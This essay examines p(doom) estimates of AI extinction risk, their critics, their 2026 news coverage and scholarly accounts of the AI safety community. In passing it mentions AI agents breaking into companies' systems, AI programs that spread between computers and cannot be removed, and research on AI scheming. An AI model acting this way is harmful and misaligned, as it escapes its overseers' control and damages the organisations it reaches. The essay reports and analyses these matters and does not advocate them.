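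The comparison with catching a ball is the weakest part of the essay. Players have good instincts because they have seen thousands of balls land. Nobody has practice predicting human extinction, so there is little reason to trust a gut feeling about it more than a stated probability. The essay's point about false authority is much stronger and applies directly to p(doom).

Rationalists remembered the essay selectively. *The Credence Assumption*, which criticizes the idea that beliefs are probabilities, cites the essay's line "The laws of probability are laws, not suggestions" as an example of that idea, although the essay advises people not to invent probabilities. Yudkowsky still dislikes p(doom), although lists of p(doom) estimates put his above 95%. The book he wrote with Nate Soares in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a conditional prediction as its title and gives no percentage.

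### Reference classes, theories and track records

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most thorough critique of these numbers. They object to governments relying on extinction forecasts, but not to researchers or companies making them. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release of open AI models, owes those people a reason they could accept, and "an expert said 10%" is not one. They argue that a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic in three ways, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

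An insurer can predict a driver's risk from a *reference class*, a set of similar drivers. Two reasonable choices of class might give answers that differ by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Forecasters of AI risk have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and that Philip Tetlock's forecasters do well on events that look unique, such as a country leaving the euro. But they think extinction by AI is much closer to unique than such events.

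A reliable theory can substitute for past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can estimate from nuclear tests how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has such a theory of how companies and governments will handle powerful AI.

Without either, a forecaster can appeal only to a good track record, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, one of whom never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it takes on the order of a hundred million questions to show that the other forecaster is better by the logarithmic score,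 and about a trillion by the Brier score.

This example makes the problem look worse than it is. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions are enough to tell them apart with the logarithmic score. If all the questions are about such rare events, roughly a thousand are enough. A patient researcher could collect that many, but they would be about events like dam failures or sudden coups, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore still right about extinction.

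They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by saying about 0.5%, which is 50 times the lower figure.

That 0.5% is a sensible number for someone who decides by expected value, but it describes the forecaster's beliefs poorly. Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which won a prize from Open Philanthropy, similarly argues that averages mislead in estimates like Carlsmith's, when each step is uncertain by orders of magnitude. Bates calculates a best estimate of about 1.6%, and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a risk of 0.1%, or hard to control,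 with a risk of 10%. The average is about 5%, but a funder who knew only the average might overlook the most useful project, which is finding out which is true.

Several people replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, host Liron Shapira accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This misses their argument, since they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and deny only that p(doom) estimates are reliable enough for policy. Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, gave a better answer in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman argued that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well, and that governments can use them alongside scenarios and other tools. Narayanan and Kapoor already support forecasts of what AI will be able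 to do, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a good record on those forecasts should count toward trusting someone's estimate of extinction risk.

The most damaging reply to Narayanan and Kapoor came from a reader of their essay, who observed that uncertainty about the risk weakens both sides' arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and say that such restrictions would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They would answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if it is high.

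Another reader thought p(doom) was unsuited to policy for a different reason. Officials deciding whether to fund asteroid defenses need to know the risk without them, which astronomers can estimate. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable anyway to sell them. A p(doom) of 5% may already assume a great deal of safety work, in which case it would be a mistake to treat it as a reason to relax.

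### Copied estimates

Knowing Ord's figures changed MichaelA's views considerably, because Ord was clever and had thought about the subject for much longer. This is a sensible way to form a belief, but anyone who later treats the two people's estimates as separate evidence will partly count Ord's view twice. MichaelA therefore asked people to share their "independent impressions" too, meaning what they would think if they ignored everyone else's opinion.

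Two people's matching estimates should move an onlooker further if they rest on separate evidence. Suppose everyone starts with a P(doom) of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Ann studies AI and arrives at 10%, or 1 to 9, so her evidence multiplied the odds by 11. Ben also says 10%. If he found separate evidence of the same strength, an onlooker should multiply the odds by 11 twice, which gives 121 to 99, or 55%. If he copied Ann, the onlooker should stay at 10%.

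Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI. In 2024 he said his independent impression of P(doom) was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after allowing for the views of others. Newspapers usually print the lower range. Averaging that range with the estimates of less worried experts counts their views twice, because Hinton had already adjusted for them.

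People in this field also talk to each other a lot. Carlsmith warned that his friends and colleagues were "heavily selected" for being worried about AI. He thanked Nick Beckstead for guidance on the report and Evan Hubinger, Karnofsky, Christiano and Yudkowsky, among others, for comments. Beckstead went on to set the FTX Future Fund's credences, and Hubinger's p(doom) became international news in 2026. Their estimates could be related even if none of them copied a number, because they had read the same arguments and one another's drafts.

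The 5% estimates from Oxford in 2008, Carlsmith's report and both AI Impacts surveys confirm one another less than they may seem to, because they refer to different events: extinction by 2100, an existential catastrophe by 2070, and extinction or disempowerment. People who are unsure also favor round numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the published results of the 2022 existential risk tournament to make this problem worse, because forecasters whose pay depends on predicting each other's answers can start from the old medians and adjust them slightly. Later estimates may therefore converge only because forecasters have read the earlier ones.

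### The number in the news

On September 8, 2026, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. A colleague, Jacob Coxon, wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explained p(doom) to readers of the news site Axios the next day and collected other people's figures:

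| Person | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | About 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust |

Hinton had told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The figures also describe different events. Amodei's 25%, from September 2025, was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean human extinction. Scribner printed a chart from a separate survey in which experts put the chance of dangerous AI capabilities causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%, a figure that a reader could easily take for another p(doom).

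Critics made some of the same complaints that Yudkowsky had made in 2008. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, wrote that Hubinger's percentage sounded scientific and lent authority to "an otherwise wild claim". She also gave his deadline as 2030, though a decade from 2026 ends in 2036. Benthall (2026) took his title, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, from another researcher, Samuel Marks, and mocked the phrase, asking what could be similarly bad. Benthall prefers engineers' definition of risk, which is the probability of a hazard times the value of what is exposed to it times how vulnerable that is. P(doom) merges the hazard and the vulnerability, so it doesn't show whether to work on preventing dangerous AI or on helping people survive it.

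Benthall noted that the warnings came as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. An alarming number might help them by making their products seem powerful. But it might also bring regulation, and companies rarely advertise their products as potentially deadly, so the motive is hard to establish. The heads of other leading laboratories have been more careful. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said only that the risk was big enough to take seriously, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had earlier called it nonzero and worth researching carefully.

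Within days of Hubinger's post, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should pace their development of the most advanced AI. In *P(doom)* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher reports that Altman and Musk then said they wanted to do the same. AI agents had recently broken into several companies' systems, so the percentage probably had little to do with these statements. Ronacher thought Amodei's most persuasive point was his description of AI programs that spread between computers and that nobody can remove. This is a threat that readers can picture and engineers can start working on.

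Campaigners sometimes use P(doom) estimates and sometimes avoid them. PauseAI, the group that Greg Colbourn supports, keeps a public list of them. The Center for AI Safety included no estimate in its 2023 statement, a single sentence that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with the statement but admired its bluntness. Leaving out an estimate made the statement easier to sign, because people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both agree with it.

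We have little good evidence of how these numbers affect the people who hear them. IT Brew asked its readers, "is 5% good or bad?" Khan took 15% as grounds for optimism. The format may matter too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, people gave far higher estimates as percentages than as odds. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that officials then take only vague fears from them.

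Tim Harford, an economist and journalist, argues in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that even an accurate number may not help anyone decide what to do. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company needed to ask whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Harford sees more promise in a project of Tetlock's in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of smaller AI disasters, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Some of these may happen, so researchers can score the forecasts.

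P(doom) estimates affected at least one careful reader, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes putting off the subject for years, afraid of what he might feel obliged to do if he settled on a number. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he wondered how he could face his young grandson without working to reduce it. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, hosted by the poker player Liv Boeree, and remained far less worried than Yudkowsky.

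In 2026 Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. He wrote that if they lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save on average 0.1% of the world's population, or more than eight million lives. The multiplication is right, but nobody knows whether mathematicians can lower the risk by that much, or at all. He also gave a reason that doesn't depend on this figure. He didn't know how worried he ought to be, and with so much at stake he wanted as many people as possible to think about it.

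## How scholars, journalists and critics describe the culture

At one of the forums on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer hosted, he went round the room and asked the guests for their p(doom), as Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, recalls. Three works from 2024 help explain how a habit of rationalist forums reached the US Senate. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, wrote *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* with four colleagues from Princeton. Nate Silver wrote the book *On the Edge*. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on AI safety, wrote a paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle". They used different kinds of evidence and arrived at different causes:

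| Account | Main evidence | Main explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Grants, career advice, web forums, research papers and prize contests | Institutions and money |
| Silver | About 200 interviews, and his own years among gamblers | Temperament |
| Gebru and Torres | Leading figures' writings, investigative reporting and histories of eugenics | Ideology |

### Forums, forecasts and prizes

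As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed kept meeting people at academic and industry events who worried about superintelligent AI, a close-knit group on the margins of discussions about AI. When Sam Bankman-Fried began funding them in 2022, she wanted to see what effect the money would have. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she says her team began by examining grants from his FTX Future Fund and also looked at the career site 80,000 Hours. Some computer science professors had used the fund's money to take a semester off teaching, and thought of it as an ordinary research grant.

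Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, the university's center for technology policy, lists the four activities that the researchers think sustain it: forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce each other. The researchers imagine a student whose worries, career and reading are all shaped by this community. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading about how to make them safer.

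The term "epistemic community" comes from political science, where it usually has a stricter meaning than the one Ahmed's team uses. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies the term to AI researchers in general and defines it as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Critics of AI safety dispute this recognition. Ahmed's team requires only shared values and methods, so calling AI safety an epistemic community in their sense does not imply that its members are right.

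Their discussion of forecasting bears most directly on betting. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) had already described forecasting AI's capabilities over various time horizons as a common feature of safety research. Ahmed's team sees it as both a source of information and one of the practices that hold the community together. A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon gives people a reason to change careers and to skip slow checks such as peer review. They then do more of the work that makes such forecasts seem important.

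Ahmed suspects that nobody will answer for the forecasts. She told Overthink she was curious what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say when the time was up, and whether they would have "some new excuse". Those deadlines have not passed. Her criticism looks weak so far for forecasts of what AI can do, because forecasters have mostly underestimated it and some publish grades of their own predictions. The criticism is much stronger for forecasts of extinction, because nobody can grade them.

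The study describes the four activities better than it shows their effects. Testing whether forecasts keep people in the field would require comparing people who read them with similar people who did not. Ahmed also interviewed people who work on alignment, apparently for a separate study, and found most of them earnest. Not all considered themselves effective altruists. Some people wore the movement's T-shirts but said they only liked the company.

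Ahmed's most specific complaint is about disclosure. When she presented the paper, a philosopher asked whether the community had rules like those for tobacco-funded research. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had instead seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's ties to effective altruism. Readers who don't know about such ties may count several reports from the same circle as independent.

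### The River and the Village

Silver groups effective altruists and rationalists with poker players in what he calls "the River". He places philosophers and forecasters upriver, venture capitalists and hedge fund managers in the middle, and casino gamblers downriver. Offshore gambling and cryptocurrency businesses form an "Archipelago" beyond the reach of most regulators. The River's rival is "the Village", made up of people in government, much of the media and parts of academia, mostly with center-left politics.

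Silver found that people across the River use the same vocabulary, including "expected value" and "Bayesian priors", and often know each other. They tend to be analytical, competitive, contrarian and comfortable with risk. They also like what he calls decoupling, which means judging an idea apart from its context. In the dispute over the Policy Analysis Market, for example, Robin Hanson saw the market as a way to collect information, while the senators saw it as a way for people to make money from deaths.

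Critics usually say that the River is too loose a category. Silver describes its members by traits that also help decide who belongs, so it is unsurprising that members share those traits. They disagree about how much to stake, the most basic question in gambling. A professional who risks 2% of a bankroll on each hand has little in common with Bankman-Fried, who defended staking everything again and again. Its members also disagree about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants companies to stop building more powerful systems, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants them to go faster. Readers can therefore infer from membership how someone is likely to argue, but very little about what they will conclude.

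The Village is an even looser category, since it includes newspaper editors, civil servants and professors of literature. And many of the people who made AI risk respectable worked at universities, including Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

Silver counts himself as part of the River, which gave him access to gatherings that Ahmed could only read about but also affected whom he met. Gamblers who went broke early seldom become well known enough to be interviewed, so a book built on interviews with successful risk-takers will make taking risks look wiser than it is. Silver partly corrects for this by writing at length about Bankman-Fried. His account is the best of the three at describing manners, and the only one that uses gambling to explain much of the culture.

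### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world, and cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

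Gebru and Torres begin their history with the followers of Francis Galton, who wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. They call this the first wave of eugenics. In the 1990s, genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation, and they call the movements that welcomed this a second wave. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves, since he popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, the word dates from 1957 but the movement only from the late 1980s, when Max More and Tom Morrow were starting *Extropy*.

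Gebru and Torres argue that, besides this ancestry and many of their members, the seven movements share a belief that technology will bring either paradise or apocalypse, a preoccupation with IQ, discriminatory attitudes, and very rich backers. In their view, these beliefs drive companies to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, adds that the language of safety helps the builders "evade accountability" for harm they are already doing.

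Torres went further, telling Hendrix that without these ideologies, hardly anyone would be discussing AGI today. Profit explains why Google and Microsoft invested, but Torres thinks it doesn't explain why anyone founded DeepMind or OpenAI. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had been involved in these circles. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find funding, and Sam Altman has credited him with getting many people interested in AGI.

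Some critics have called Gebru and Torres's account a conspiracy theory that connects people through their friends and donors. Others say it treats movements that often disagree with each other as one. Gebru and Torres reply that they are describing what drives the race to build AGI, and that many people at AI companies reject these views or have never heard of them. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if engineers can serve an ideology they don't hold, it is unclear what behavior would count as evidence against the theory.

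A second reply is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. Galton also invented correlation and regression, and researchers now use both to measure whether algorithms discriminate by race. Origins matter if the old attitudes have survived, so the strongest part of the paper's historical case is its quotations from living people. But offensive remarks by prominent members don't show that the fear of losing control of AI is mistaken.

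Two of their points hold even if the link to eugenics is weak. The first is that engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is for, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system meant to do any task. The second is Torres's point that the "humanity" whose potential an existential catastrophe would destroy can include whatever species replaces ours, and that staying as we are forever might count as a catastrophe. But most people who hear a p(doom) on the news assume it means the chance that everyone dies.

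### Whose harm counts

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, builds on the work of Ahmed's team and of Gebru and Torres. It argues that the AI safety field treats some people's suffering as catastrophe and other people's as mere bias, and that it puts harm to Black people in the second group. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. The share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

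The method produces some of this contrast. The models had to put each paper into exactly one class, and the instructions defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A paper about racist software would therefore usually be classed as ethics, even if it concerned safety in the ordinary sense. The vocabulary result is more convincing. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in terms of safety, so researchers on both sides seem to keep the two subjects separate.

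The same boundary appears in the frameworks that AI companies publish to explain when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most have thresholds for biological weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. But Silva relies on Gebru and Torres for the history of the field, so the paper adds no separate evidence that AI safety descends from eugenics.

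### Insularity and peer review

Complaints about the culture also come from people close to it. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that gave over $205 million to AI work in less than two years. It describes a field where researchers, funders and company staff share offices and houses and sometimes sleep together. METR, for example, grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and hired people from AI companies and effective altruist organizations. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said that until recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone who is "trying to recruit you to their religion".

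Many safety researchers post their work on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead of sending it to journals. When Krueger asked why, they told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Academics who study language complain that newcomers keep rediscovering known methods. One group of researchers compared studies of scheming by AI with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago, in which people wanted so badly to see apes use language that they believed they saw it.

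The researchers who skip peer review can point out that it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Skipping it is reasonable if something else catches mistakes. Forecasters learn whether they were right when their questions resolve, but someone who interprets a model's behavior as scheming has no such check.

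*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring sheet for journals, funders and laboratories, and a scale of disclosure for results too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. Navaie's reasoning is that a safety researcher has to show that something will not happen, even when somebody tries to make it happen. Even if a model behaves well in 99.9% of tests, which would impress most engineers, a safety researcher needs to know about the other 0.1%.

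To see how far the field falls short, Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study:

| Practice | Papers out of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Discusses remaining risk or limitations | 9 |
| Reports worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 |
| Reports completely | 1 |
| Has independent verification of its main claim | 0 |

Navaie did all the coding alone, and ten papers are very few. Even if the true rate of independent verification were as high as 28%, a sample that small could plausibly include no verified papers. But the top and bottom rows fit what others say about rationalists, which is that they readily admit they may be wrong but seldom ask outsiders to check their work. The code would not address Silva and Oduro's complaint, since a field can verify its results carefully and still choose its problems narrowly. Navaie also accepts that no finite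 set of tests can establish that a general-purpose system is safe, which is close to what Gebru and Torres say about testing.

### What would probably have happened anyway

None of these works isolates the influence of people who bet. One way to estimate it is to look for the same ideas and habits among people who had no contact with bettors.

People have come to fear machines without any influence from gamblers. Samuel Butler and Alan Turing expected machines to take control long before the Extropians. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines became more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". Geoffrey Hinton, who came to AI through academia and Google, developed the same fear after language models surprised him. Systems that good would have alarmed some of their inventors even without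 the gambling, forecasting and rationalist communities.

Effective altruists turned the argument from expected value into grants and careers, but they could also have learned it from philosophers, without poker. I. J. Good made a version of it in 1970. In 1984 the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. Combined with even a small probability of extinction, this claim makes most of the case for longtermism.

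Some figures for AI risk would have appeared without LessWrong. Navaie notes that aircraft designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours, and nuclear regulators also quantify the risk that remains after every precaution. In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie was already asking colleagues when they expected human-level machines. But an engineer's figure rests on tests of parts and records of failures, and Navaie thinks AI has too little such data for a numerical target to make sense. P(doom) is only a personal credence. Statisticians have used such credences for decades, but they usually collected them through formal interviews with specialists, not by asking people at social gatherings.

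The atomic scientists were also mathematically trained people who feared that their own field might destroy civilization. Since 1947, their *Bulletin* has used the Doomsday Clock to express the danger as minutes to midnight. The clock has no resolution criteria and implies no probability, and nobody expects each physicist to have a personal estimate. One comparison can't prove much, but it suggests that fear of catastrophe alone doesn't lead scientists to exchange probability estimates.

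Academics sometimes bet on disaster. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected overpopulation to cause shortages, bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years. The prices fell, and Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576. People still tell the story because such bets are rare in most fields. People arguing about AI have made dozens, along with forecasts scored in bits, rules about what counts as a gold medal, and markets on whether somebody will win a prize. This is hard to explain without Hanson, the blogs he and his colleagues wrote, and readers who already enjoyed odds.

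Philip Tetlock began his work on forecasting tournaments long before rationalist blogs existed, and he would have developed his methods without the rationalists. Applying those methods to human extinction, however, required money and contacts from effective altruists.

Torres's claim about AGI is too strong. The founders of AI research were aiming at human-level machines in the 1950s, and cheap computing and large amounts of text would eventually have made language models profitable. The history of DeepMind does suggest that transhumanists and rationalists made the race start sooner, perhaps by several years, though nobody can measure this. They probably also made organized work on safety start sooner, since MIRI had worked on it for over a decade before most computer science departments took an interest. But they influenced DeepMind through their ideas about superintelligence and their access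 to investors, and that influence would have been much the same if they had never made a bet.

Safety research has since spread far beyond these communities. The shares reported in Silva imply that the ten conferences had about 35 safety papers in 2020 and about 1,300 in 2025, too many to have come from one small social circle. About 94% of safety papers at these conferences rely on automated metrics, the usual method in machine learning. The researchers may never have read *Extropy* or made a forecast, and most could do the same work without estimating p(doom).
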